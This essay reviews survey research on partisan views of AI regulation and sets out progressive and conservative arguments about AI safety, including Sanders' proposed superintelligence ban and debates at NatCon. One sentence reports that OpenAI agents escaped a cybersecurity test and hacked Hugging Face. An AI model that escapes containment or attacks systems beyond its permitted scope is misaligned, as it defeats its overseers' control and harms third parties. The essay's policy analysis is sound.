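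The algorithm produced eleven groups. Among people who gave a view either way, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. The least favourable were religious people with traditional views on family and morality. The most favourable were secular people who were liberal about private life and had little confidence in institutions. Views of AI did not consistently follow a divide between traditional and modern values, since three other religious groups were at 60% to 61% and the most secular and cosmopolitan liberals were at 54%.

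The groups accounted for only 0.70% of the variation in views of AI, which means that a typical group was about 4 points above or below the average of 57%. That is a small difference for groups so unlike one another in religion and politics, though 0.70% makes it sound smaller than it is. When a question has only two answers, even a sizeable gap between groups explains little of the variation. For instance, the 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI would account for about 6% if the parties were equal in size.

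Flanders and Nungsari repeated the sorting with equal numbers of people from each country. Many people changed groups, and the range of group scores widened to 50.5%–67.6%, but the groups still explained only about 1% of the variation. We should therefore give little weight to any one group's score. The finding that broad values are only weakly linked to views of AI is more reliable.

Values did matter within some groups. The secular, cosmopolitan liberals agree on cultural questions, but those on the economic left, who support redistribution, were less favourable to AI than the rest of the group. This could reflect concern about who will profit from AI, though respondents weren't asked why.

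These findings have two limits. The United States was only one of 24 samples, so averaging across them could hide a divide specific to Americans, as it could in the seven-country experiment. The survey question also measures people's overall opinion of AI rather than their views on what anyone should do about it, so those who think AI is good for humanity may still want strict rules for it.

### Who wants a slowdown or a ban

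*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,099 American adults, collected from May to July 2023 as part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The data are more than three years old and come from a time when Republicans were the more worried party, but they are still useful because the survey covered two kinds of safety measure in some detail.

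People answered three questions about slowing AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation, and three about banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in machines. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for a slowdown and 4.7 for the bans, so people were almost as willing to endorse the stronger measures.

Bullock and colleagues then added possible explanations in stages. Demographic characteristics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI systems raised this to 20% to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. With the other factors held constant, people one standard deviation above average in perceived risk were about 0.5 standard deviations more supportive of a slowdown, and 0.59 standard deviations more supportive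 of bans, than people with average perceived risk.

Perceived risk was a much better predictor here than it was of agreement that "AI requires regulation" in the seven-country survey. The difference probably has a lot to do with the questions. Someone who thinks AI will be wonderful may still want it regulated, but has little reason to want it slowed down or banned. Chinese respondents, for example, were the most optimistic about AI in the seven-country survey and the most supportive of regulating it.

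The American result is also partly circular. One of the four questions about risk asked whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and answering yes almost implies supporting a ban on superhuman AI. The analysis doesn't show whether people believed in the risk before they supported a ban. In Kahan's climate experiment, people's opinion of a remedy affected whether they believed in the danger. Similarly, someone who dislikes AI for other reasons and would welcome a ban might be more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

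Trust in AI systems predicted less support for both slowdowns and bans. Trust in AI companies predicted less support for a slowdown, but did not predict support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk. People who trusted governments more as part of the AI system were also less likely to want a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). People who trust governments also tend to trust companies, and trust in companies goes with wanting fewer restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found that trust in government predicted more support for slowdowns and bans only when they compared people with equal trust in companies and AI systems. This positive effect makes sense if people want regulation only when they think regulators are competent.

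The main measure also mixes trust with beliefs about government power. Two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and a person can believe they have it without trusting them to use it well. In the seven-country survey, trust in government had no significant effect on whether people thought AI required regulation, but people who trusted government more were more likely to prefer government rules over rules made by firms.

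Politics had a small effect in an unexpected direction. Before accounting for trust and risk, Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives supported bans more than liberals did, but found no difference in support for slowing AI down. A general dislike of regulation can't explain this, because a ban is the more drastic measure.

The wording of the questions might explain why conservatives responded differently to a slowdown and to bans. Two of the three questions about a slowdown used the phrase "government regulation", while none of the questions about bans mentioned government. Conservatives may have been at least as worried as liberals, but put off by the phrase. Alternatively, religious conservatives might object particularly to machine sentience, the subject of one question about bans. Two of the questions about bans also specified a *global* ban, which ought to have deterred anyone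 who objects to international control. Either these conservatives did not mind acting with other countries, or they hadn't thought about what enforcing a global ban would involve.

### Where the American parties divide

The party divide is clearer among politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and about 500 in 2023, after it. The samples were separate, so the figures compare two groups of officials rather than tracking individuals.

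In 2022, 75% of Democratic and 43% of Republican officials agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". A year later, the figures were 84% and 68%. The gap halved from 32 points to 16 because Republican support rose by 25 points and Democratic support by only 9. Each percentage is based on 174 to 296 officials, and the narrowing is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

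Hatz and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations on most questions about AI's effects. Across the whole sample, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 48% expected fewer jobs. The parties differed more over policy. Democrats were more supportive of auditing AI used in hiring, stricter requirements for AI in court decisions, and rules to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

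But Democratic officials also supported higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules, wage subsidies and a universal basic income more strongly than Republicans did. These are the parties' usual economic disagreements, applied to AI. Democrats were also more supportive of subsidies for making computer chips and advanced AI hardware in the United States, which would help AI developers. We would not expect that difference if Democrats had simply been more cautious about AI. A greater willingness to let the government intervene in the economy would explain their stronger support for both the audits and the subsidies.

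A party cue might also explain Democratic officials' support for subsidies, since Joe Biden signed a law subsidising chip factories in August 2022, between the two surveys. It is harder to explain Republican officials' move towards regulation this way, because a Democrat was president. The publicity about ChatGPT is a more likely cause, although Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other events of that year.

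Local officials are not typical of their parties' voters. They deal with government all the time, and the candidates for Congress in Converse's study had more consistent opinions than the public did. A 32-point gap among officials in 2022 therefore doesn't mean voters were equally divided. Even these officials had not thought much about AI. Over half said they would not feel adequately informed making decisions about it.

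In the 2025 and 2026 polls of the public, Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to want AI developed slowly, and Republicans were more eager for the United States to lead.

### Whether to act, who should act and at what cost

Ideology may have little effect on whether people want something done about AI, and more effect on who they think should do it and how much national advantage they would give up. This would fit many of these results, though the evidence supports some parts of it better than others.

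Most people want AI regulated, in both American parties and in all seven countries of the experiment. Economic ideology barely predicted agreement that "AI requires regulation", a statement that doesn't specify who would regulate. The American questions that produced large party gaps all mentioned the government. Local officials responded to a statement about regulation "by the government", UMass pollsters asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly, and Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little. Some of those gaps may come from the word "government", but the surveys also differ in country, year and type of respondent. Measuring the word's effect would require an experiment that randomly varied it within one sample.

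The evidence on who should act is mixed. Among local officials, Democrats wanted more government action even where it would promote AI, which fits the explanation well. The AIMS result also fits if conservatives accepted bans but were wary of "government regulation". But in the only direct test, Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that the left would prefer government rules to rules made by firms, and found only a modest difference.

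That test may have been too crude. An American conservative who distrusts Washington may also distrust large technology companies, but the experiment made people choose between the two, with no option for courts, state governments or independent auditors. Answers to the three-question index also mean different things in different countries. Supporting public ownership of industry is unusual in the United States but is the official position in China. The result is therefore good evidence against a worldwide rule that the left wants governments to control AI and the right wants companies to, but much weaker evidence about American parties.

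National advantage is the part of the explanation with the most direct American evidence. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to place high importance on leading the world in AI. Across countries, people in the two leading AI powers were the least willing to accept international rules. The Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this reflects each country's competitive position. If they are right, how much Republicans and Democrats value their country's lead should also affect which rules they prefer.

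But people can say a lead is important and still be willing to give it up. Many Republicans who want the United States to lead also say that AI is developing too fast, and questions about one goal at a time can't show which they would give up. The seven-country experiment did measure trade-offs, but it described international rules as "agreed internationally by many countries" and didn't suggest that a rival might cheat or stay out. A conservative could accept such rules and still reject a pause that applied only to American companies, and the argument about competition with China depends on that difference.

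Existing data could settle some of this. In the American part of the experiment, 2,012 people each judged nine pairs of proposals, which is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between the economic left and right on any of the three features. Testing the effect of party would require a new survey. It could add a fourth feature to the proposals, stating whether China would follow the same rules, and compare how much that changed Democrats' and Republicans' choices.

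## The argument that progressive values should shape AI development

In American politics, "progressive" usually refers to the left of the Democratic Party and the unions, environmental groups and civil-rights organisations allied with it. Some people who say that progressive values should shape AI mean that those values should govern the institutions that build and own it. Others mean that developers should build the values into what AI models say. A person can accept one claim and reject the other. For example, a socialist might want the public to own the largest AI companies but want their chatbots to be politically neutral. A company could train its chatbot to speak inclusively while opposing a union for its own staff.

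Most of the argument on the left is about institutions, and much of it begins with competition between companies.

### Racing for profit

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that competition for profit makes AI companies take risks that nobody else has agreed to. His argument has three premises:

- The company that wins the race keeps most of the reward, while a disaster would fall mostly on other people.
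- Safety work takes time, and a company that falls behind loses customers and investors.
- Good intentions don't remove the pressure, because advanced AI costs more than well-meaning founders can pay for themselves.

An invented example shows how the first premise works. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a new system now or spend six more months testing it. Releasing it now would earn shareholders an extra $50 billion, but adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost everyone else $100 trillion. The expected losses are:

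Shareholders: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Everyone else: 0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

Early release is profitable for shareholders, who gain $50 billion and risk $10 billion, even though the expected harm to everyone else is 20 times the gain.

Lovely's best evidence comes from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, over the objections of staff, some of whom called it "a pathological liar". In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to every employee. Most threatened to accept, and Altman returned within a week. Later reporting suggested that the board acted because it mistrusted Altman, not because of an immediate safety concern. The episode still supports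 the third premise, because a board with full legal authority could not hold out against the people who supplied the money and labour.

Heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026, which also fits Lovely's account. A company that could slow down alone without losing out to competitors would not need to ask them to slow down too.

But countries can race without a profit motive. The Soviet Union hurried to build nuclear and biological weapons, and its safety record includes the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. Governments do have some reasons for caution that companies lack, because they have to worry about unemployment and unrest as well as growth. It is hard to say whether those reasons would outweigh military rivalry.

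Lovely now gives that rivalry more weight. He announced his 2026 book *Obsolete* in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, which divides the alignment problem into four layers: getting machines to do what people want, wanting the right things, competition between companies, and competition between countries. He concludes that the only adequate response to machines that could replace all human labour is to stop building them. He writes that he had looked for milder proposals, partly so that people in power would take him seriously.

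### Who an aligned AI would serve

Even if engineers solve alignment in the narrow sense that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge want, everyone else might want something different. In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, a long-time campaigner asks "aligned with whom?" A system could perfectly obey a dictator, an army or a profit-seeking company and still harm most of humanity.

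The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy makes the argument more systematically in his book *The Means of Prediction*. As Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) summarises it, control of data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy now matters as control of factories did for Marx, because whoever has it chooses AI systems' objectives. Social media companies, for example, had algorithms maximise engagement, and the algorithms learned to use outrage and envy to keep people scrolling, which served the companies' aims at the users' expense.

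This shows that owners' interests are likely to come first. The stronger conclusion, that alignment without a change of ownership would leave most people no better off, needs more premises:

- AI mostly replaces workers instead of making them more productive, so wages fall.
- Little of the gain reaches other people through lower prices or taxes.
- People whose labour nobody needs lose their main means of bargaining for a share.

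The companies say they intend something close to replacing workers. OpenAI defines its goal as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", and Altman wrote in 2021 that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted. The premise about prices and taxes is the weakest. If aligned AI made good medical advice nearly free, most people would benefit whoever owned the system. The premise about bargaining is more persuasive, and it holds even if prices fall, since people could be richer than they are now and still depend on the goodwill of a few owners.

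People who accept this argument must still decide which policies to ask for. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times column, the conservative Ross Douthat describes a choice between protecting human jobs and taxing AI's profits to pay everyone an income. Keeping people in their jobs may be inefficient, but it preserves their dignity and political power, and it could be a hedge against a rogue AI. An income from AI might free people from work they dislike. Some of the industry's leaders already favour this option. Altman has funded an experiment with a basic income, and Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income". But taxing profits doesn't change who owns AI, so people would receive money without gaining a say in what AI systems do.

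The ownership argument also assumes that alignment works. Jacobin presents Kasy's concern as an alternative to the fear of a robot uprising, but both concerns could be valid. Ownership matters most if people can control AI, because otherwise the owner of a system is in the same danger as everyone else.

### A say for workers and the public

Many progressives want the people affected by AI to have a say in how employers and governments use it. They reason that people deserve a voice in decisions that greatly affect them, and that judging what a system is for takes no technical training. In a review of Kasy's book, the economist David Autor (2026) argues that nobody needs a doctorate in computer science to decide whether AI should obey copyright law. Kasy proposes spreading control over AI's objectives through democratic government. Autor thinks this proposal follows naturally from Kasy's analysis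 but expects many readers to be uncomfortable with it.

Giving people a say over how AI is deployed could do a lot to address job loss and workplace surveillance, but it would do little to prevent loss of control, because a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a vote on how customers may use AI would not have prevented this.

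The Common Dreams piece proposes intervening at an earlier stage. Training the largest models takes advanced chips, building permits, electricity and water, all of which governments can restrict. The piece calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training such models until developers meet safety, environmental, labour and transparency standards. Data centres for hospitals, universities and ordinary computing would be exempt.

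Employees of AI companies could also intervene early, but they don't always favour caution. Google's staff objected to Bard, but OpenAI's staff backed Altman when the board, whose job was to put humanity first, dismissed him. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Giving employees like these more power could well speed up the race.

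Some socialists doubt that more democracy is enough. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticises Benanav, who wrote a detailed plan for a post-capitalist economy, for assuming that socialism failed because its procedures were not democratic enough. On this view, better procedures alone cannot manage a technology as unstable as AI.

### What Sanders has proposed

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont and the best-known socialist in American politics, has put forward the most far-reaching progressive proposals. His early proposals were mainly about work. In October 2025 he called for a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay and a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers with machines.

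He has since turned his attention to the risk of losing control of AI. On April 29, 2026, he brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the US Capitol to discuss that danger, according to Common Dreams. He called for common safety standards and progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. A treaty would address the common objection that slowing down would only hand the lead to China.

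Sanders has also worked with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, to propose a moratorium on new data centres. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that they want to buy time for federal safeguards, protect communities and the environment, and make sure workers benefit. The bill would also block exports of advanced chips to countries that don't have laws protecting workers, the environment and humanity from AI.

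On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its main provisions appear in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders:

- It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.
- It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models.
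- The regulator, a cabinet-level agency, would monitor the most capable systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".
- The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and would use export controls to the same end.

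The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The usual definition requires a system to outperform people at nearly everything. A prosecutor could argue that some products on sale in 2026 already meet the looser definition. Developers facing 20 years in prison would need to know in advance which systems the ban covers.

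Sanders attributes the danger to "Big Tech oligarchs", but little in the bill is distinctively socialist. The summary contains nothing about taxing profits, public ownership or seats for workers on company boards. The ban covers any person or entity, so it would apply to a workers' cooperative as much as to OpenAI. In this respect the bill is closer to Lovely's call to stop than to Kasy's call for democratic control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

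### Would different owners be safer?

Redistribution changes who bears the economic risks of AI. For example, a share of AI's profits would help a worker who loses a job. But redistribution can't shift the risk of extinction from one group to another, because everyone would die.

Taxing profits would not do much to slow the race either. In the invented example, a 50% tax would halve the shareholders' gain from early release, to $25 billion. It would also halve their expected loss, to $5 billion, so the gain would still be five times the expected loss. Liability, by contrast, makes the company pay for harm to others, though no company could pay $100 trillion. A dividend might create support for faster AI development. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, which gives them a reason to welcome drilling, and an AI dividend would give voters a similar reason to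 welcome AI.

Public ownership could do more. In the example, a public developer that took everyone's losses into account would wait, because the $1 trillion in expected harm far exceeds the $50 billion gain. A government that took over every leading developer in its country would also end the competition among them.

Public ownership on its own would not end competition between countries. Suppose two countries each have a public developer, and each early release carries a separate 1% chance of disaster. If both go ahead, the total risk is about 2%. If only one waits, the risk falls to 1%, but the country that waits falls behind. Both would be safer if both waited, but neither has much reason to wait unless it can check that the other has stopped. A treaty with inspections addresses this problem directly.

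Public ownership also makes the same government both the owner and the regulator of AI, so mistakes are less likely to be caught. It doesn't make alignment any easier, since a public laboratory would face the same technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system. New owners could, however, decide not to build one. A ban or an enforceable pause therefore addresses loss of control more directly than redistribution or public ownership, whatever their other merits.

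### Does the left take AI seriously?

These proposals assume that AI is powerful or soon will be, and part of the left denies this. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans accuses left-wing intellectuals of dismissing the technology. He quotes writers in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 who describe large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as machines that predict words or rearrange old text. He traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender, who with three co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Bender holds that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Kagan-Kans objects that this is a philosophical position that no improvement in the models could refute, and that her followers mistake it for a finding about what the models can do.

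Kagan-Kans argues that dismissing AI as fake is harmful because it leads the left to see nothing to regulate and simply wait for the bubble to burst. In autumn 2025, the magazine N+1 predicted that progress would stall. Within weeks, companies had released Gemini 3, GPT 5.1 and Opus 4.5, which Kagan-Kans considers capable enough to change daily life.

Events since then have supported his argument. Agents that can break into another company are dangerous whether or not they understand what they are doing. He is less convincing when he mocks the idea that employers will replace workers with software that can't do the work. Managers sometimes misjudge a technology, and the people they dismiss lose their wages even if the software fails.

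In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the technology writer Brian Merchant replies that most Americans already agree with the left. He points to polls showing more concern than enthusiasm about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, and majority support for state laws to regulate AI. He adds that the public cheered when Hollywood's actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. Merchant gives left-liberal critics much of the credit for this, though he admits that AI executives helped by promising to automate everyone's work.

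The polls are weak evidence that the left persuaded anyone. Concern rose among Democrats after 2023 but fell among Republicans, and the public trusts Democrats barely more than it trusts Republicans on AI. The strikes and the data-centre campaigns are better evidence, because people on the left organised many of them.

Kagan-Kans and Merchant are largely talking about different people. Kagan-Kans means academics and magazine writers, and exempts several politicians, including Sanders, while Merchant means unions, artists and campaigners. Left-wing writers could be wrong about what AI can do while left-wing campaigns succeed. Democratic voters don't seem to share the writers' view, since most Democratic voters in the UMass poll saw AI as a threat to humanity's future.

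In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, although she has organised some of the successes Merchant has in mind. Her group, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations that campaigns for AI rules in California. She thinks the left owes its recent gains largely to the industry's bad behaviour. She mainly complains that progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. The best argument for regulation she has heard came from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. She found more common ground with conservatives at the New Orleans meeting that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

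Bracy also thinks that, politically, it doesn't matter who is right about AI's potential, because AI is already changing people's lives. That is true for rules on hiring software or data centres, which would be worth having even if AI never improved, but not for a ban on superintelligence, which is only worth campaigning for if someone might build it. So the left's beliefs about AI's abilities will affect which safety measures it supports.

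*The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an article on LabourList, a British news site for Labour Party supporters, also urges the left to drop the idea that AI is "fancy autocomplete". But it warns against following American progressives who resist AI. It argues that Britain depends on services and American tech investment, so limits on AI could reduce its income and influence. It recommends that Labour instead spread the gains from AI, press companies to reduce their climate footprint and protect workers from sudden job losses.

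A British government can't nationalise OpenAI or forbid it to train a model in Texas, so redistribution is a more realistic aim in Britain than ownership. The American left can call for a ban partly because many of the leading companies are subject to American law. But redistribution doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and a disaster that began in California would also affect Britain. If Britain wants to reduce that risk, it has to persuade other governments to act, which will be harder if its own budget relies on AI's growth.

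### Progressive values in what models say

The claim that developers should build progressive values into AI models raises a different problem, because hundreds of millions of people with conflicting values use the same few systems. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) used online panels in March 2024 to ask 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four criteria were in choosing an AI service. The table shows average ratings from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

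| Criterion | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging "positive societal values" | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as safety. Both groups gave the lowest rating to having a system portray society as it should be, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call aspirational values.

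Reducing bias is different from promoting an ideal. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, but an image generator draws women in only 15% of its pictures of doctors because old photographs dominate its training data. Raising the share to 40% would make the pictures more accurate, while raising it further to 50% would give up some of that accuracy to promote an ideal of equality. Progressives can defend the first change much more easily than the second.

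Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany rated all four criteria, including both fairness and accuracy, as more important than other respondents did. The party gap on reducing bias was larger in Germany, possibly because the German comparison is between a fairly small party and everyone else, while nearly half of the American sample leaned Democratic.

The results for ideology are harder to interpret. In both countries, people on the left attached more importance to accuracy, safety and reducing bias. On aspirational values, ideology had no clear effect across the two countries combined, but its effect differed between them by 0.15 points for each step on a seven-point ideology scale. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that the issue is more polarised in the United States. Unexpectedly, though, once the analysis accounts for party, the American results tilt more towards conservatives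 valuing aspirational portrayals than the German results do. This may be because the question didn't specify whose "positive societal values" the system would encourage, so a religious conservative could easily have thought of family and faith.

People who strongly supported free speech were also more in favour of safety measures and bias reduction, even though they tend to oppose moderation in debates about social media. Perhaps they don't regard a chatbot's output as anyone's speech.

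The survey did not ask people to choose between accuracy and fairness, although a conflict between the two was in the news at the time. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew historical figures such as America's founders as people of other races, and Google stopped it from generating images of people about a week before the American survey began.

Trump cited failures of this kind in July 2025, when he signed an executive order against "woke AI". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful and put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that distorts answers. It applies only to government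 purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public.

The objection behind the order is strong when applied to aspirational values. Someone who asks for a picture of the founders wants to know what they looked like, and the developer has no mandate to present an improved version of the past without saying so. Voters can't remove a company that shapes what millions of people read. Progressives distrust that power when Elon Musk has it, so they can't consistently endorse it for a company that shares their views.

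The order has a similar weakness, because officials must make political judgements about which answers are neutral and which are dogma. Its named example of dogma is a progressive cause, and a supplier that wants to keep a federal contract has good reason to worry more about offending the administration than about being wrong. The order could also discourage bias reduction that makes a model more accurate, if developers fear that any correction involving race or sex will look ideological.

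Pluralists, who are liberals in the philosophical sense, criticise both sides for trying to settle a moral disagreement by controlling AI. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, instead of searching for the one true morality. In practice, a model could set out the main reasonable positions on abortion, or let each user choose a perspective, and still state plainly that vaccines don't cause autism. The ratings suggest that agreement is more likely on accuracy and safety, which were important to most people in both countries, than on aspirational values, about which opinion was lukewarm.

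But someone has to decide which positions count as reasonable and which questions have a factual answer, and at present AI companies do this largely out of public view. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch want developers to publish the principles behind these choices and defend them in public. This would let progressives and conservatives argue about the same principles, though it wouldn't make the choices neutral.

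## Conservative arguments for and against AI safety measures

Some American conservatives want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while others want the United States to build it before China does. Traditionalists fear that AI will harm family, work, faith and human dignity. Populists object that unelected companies are making decisions that belong to the nation. Conservatives who put national strength first worry that slowing AI development would give China the lead. People can hold more than one of these views, but the views support different safety measures.

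### Family, work and faith

In September 2025, several traditionalists spoke about AI at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025) calls the conference a premier event for the postliberal right, a movement that rejects liberalism in both the philosophical and American senses. NatCon's speakers don't represent all conservatives, but people in power listen to them. About 1,200 people registered, including many who worked in the Trump administration.

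In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Geoffrey Miller (2025), a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, argues that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. On survival, he says that nobody understands neural networks well enough to make them serve human interests. He claims that most AI safety experts see at least a 20% chance that superintelligence would doom humanity, and he puts the chance at well over 50%.

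In the talk, Miller said people who know more about AI generally give higher estimates. After a reader objected, he narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. Even the narrower claim is weak evidence, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

Most of the talk assumes that humanity survives, because Miller finds that many people dismiss extinction as speculative. He describes what he expects if the industry gets everything it hopes for:

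- AI tutors teach children whatever values the companies choose.
- Machines do every existing job, and learn any new job faster than people can retrain for it.
- Young people get used to AI companions that satisfy every desire, and real partners no longer seem worth marrying.
- People treat superintelligence as a god, though it can offer neither love nor salvation.

Miller doubts that AI companies would keep funding a universal income, which he thinks would cost $20 trillion a year. That is about two-thirds of what the US economy now produces, though an economy run by superintelligence would presumably produce far more. Miller would object even if the payments never stopped, because he thinks that supporting children helps hold families together and that a universal income would make every child a ward of the state. Progressives also fear that people would depend on a few owners, but the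 public ownership that some of them favor would not address Miller's concern about the family.

These harms can all occur even when AI obeys people, so solving alignment would not prevent them. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent all of them either, because students already cheat with AI and companies already sell AI companions. Rules on what companies may offer to children would address those problems more directly. Miller does not oppose all AI, and he advises a start-up that uses it to match people who want marriage and children.

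Other speakers at NatCon attacked transhumanism or the AI industry's business model. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, condemned transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. But Hawley also wanted AI to "empower Americans", and compared it to technologies that the law already restricts. He said that nobody expects to run a nuclear reactor in their basement, and that YouTube removes videos that infringe copyright. According to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, the founder of an AI company blamed the industry's business model for threatening the human person. Michael Toscano, a campaigner for children's online safety, wanted the administration to set up negotiations between economic interests and defenders of the family. These arguments support regulating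 AI products more than they support a ban.

Miller wants strict regulation and treaties to shut down superintelligence research worldwide, and he wants people to treat its developers as evil. Kaj Sotala, who commented on the published talk, objected that it also demonised much of the AI safety community. Miller had included "rationalists", an online community that has long worried about AI, in his list of people who worship superintelligence. Listeners who believed him would have reason to ignore many of the people who know most about the danger. Miller replied that regulation and treaties aren't enough, that stigma is the main social power available, and that technical safety work often just makes companies look responsible.

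In his reply, he explains why he would stigmatise developers, but not why he would include their critics. His treaty would also need technical experts to define the banned systems and detect violations, and a campaign against everyone in the field could drive those experts away.

### Who runs the country

Miller also joined a dispute between populists and the "tech right", the investors and executives who support Trump and mostly oppose regulation. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* quotes a report that he confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, who had just praised tech founders as heroes. Miller told Sankar that the AI industry shares "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

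Steve Bannon has made the populist case most prominently. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he called AI "the central issue of our time" and asked whether "tech bros" or the American people would run the country. He argues that AI will affect everyone's work and security, that unelected executives are deciding its direction, and that the nation should take those decisions back. Progressives who want democratic control of AI reason in much the same way, though they more often speak for workers than for the nation.

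In September 2026 Bannon shared a stage with Bernie Sanders. NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that Bannon wants a slowdown long enough for the government to write rules, but not a halt to American development. He wants the president to act immediately while Congress works on legislation. He wants the government to create a regulator later, which might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission that oversaw nuclear power in the United States after the Second World War.

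Executive action is fast, but the next president can revoke it, and a president needs authority from Congress to set up a full licensing system. Executive action also depends on a president who wants to act, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. The Atomic Energy Commission is an awkward model for an AI regulator. It had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress abolished it in 1974 partly because those aims conflicted. An AI regulator that also had to keep the United States ahead of China would have a similar conflict.

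Bannon distrusts the companies that now ask for regulation. He thinks new rules could give the largest ones a "moat" against competitors and let them shift financial risk onto the public. That could easily happen. A $50 million licence would be a minor expense for a company worth $1 trillion, but it would put most start-ups out of business. Lawmakers could protect competition by exempting small developers whose systems pose little danger, and could limit the public's financial risk by making companies liable for the harm they cause. A company's warning about AI can be true even if the company benefits from it.

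The Blaze Media article opposes concentrated power, as Bannon does, but argues for AI that anyone can run and modify on their own laptop. This would reduce the danger of a few people controlling AI, but increase the danger of criminals misusing it or a system escaping control, because nobody could recall the copies. So opposition to "tech oligarchs" isn't enough to settle whether AI should be restricted.

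Bannon tells reporters that data centres are draining aquifers. Blaze Media considers this greatly exaggerated and puts data centres' share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2%, far below that of golf courses. A large data centre could still strain the water supply in a dry county, but local permits can deal with that.

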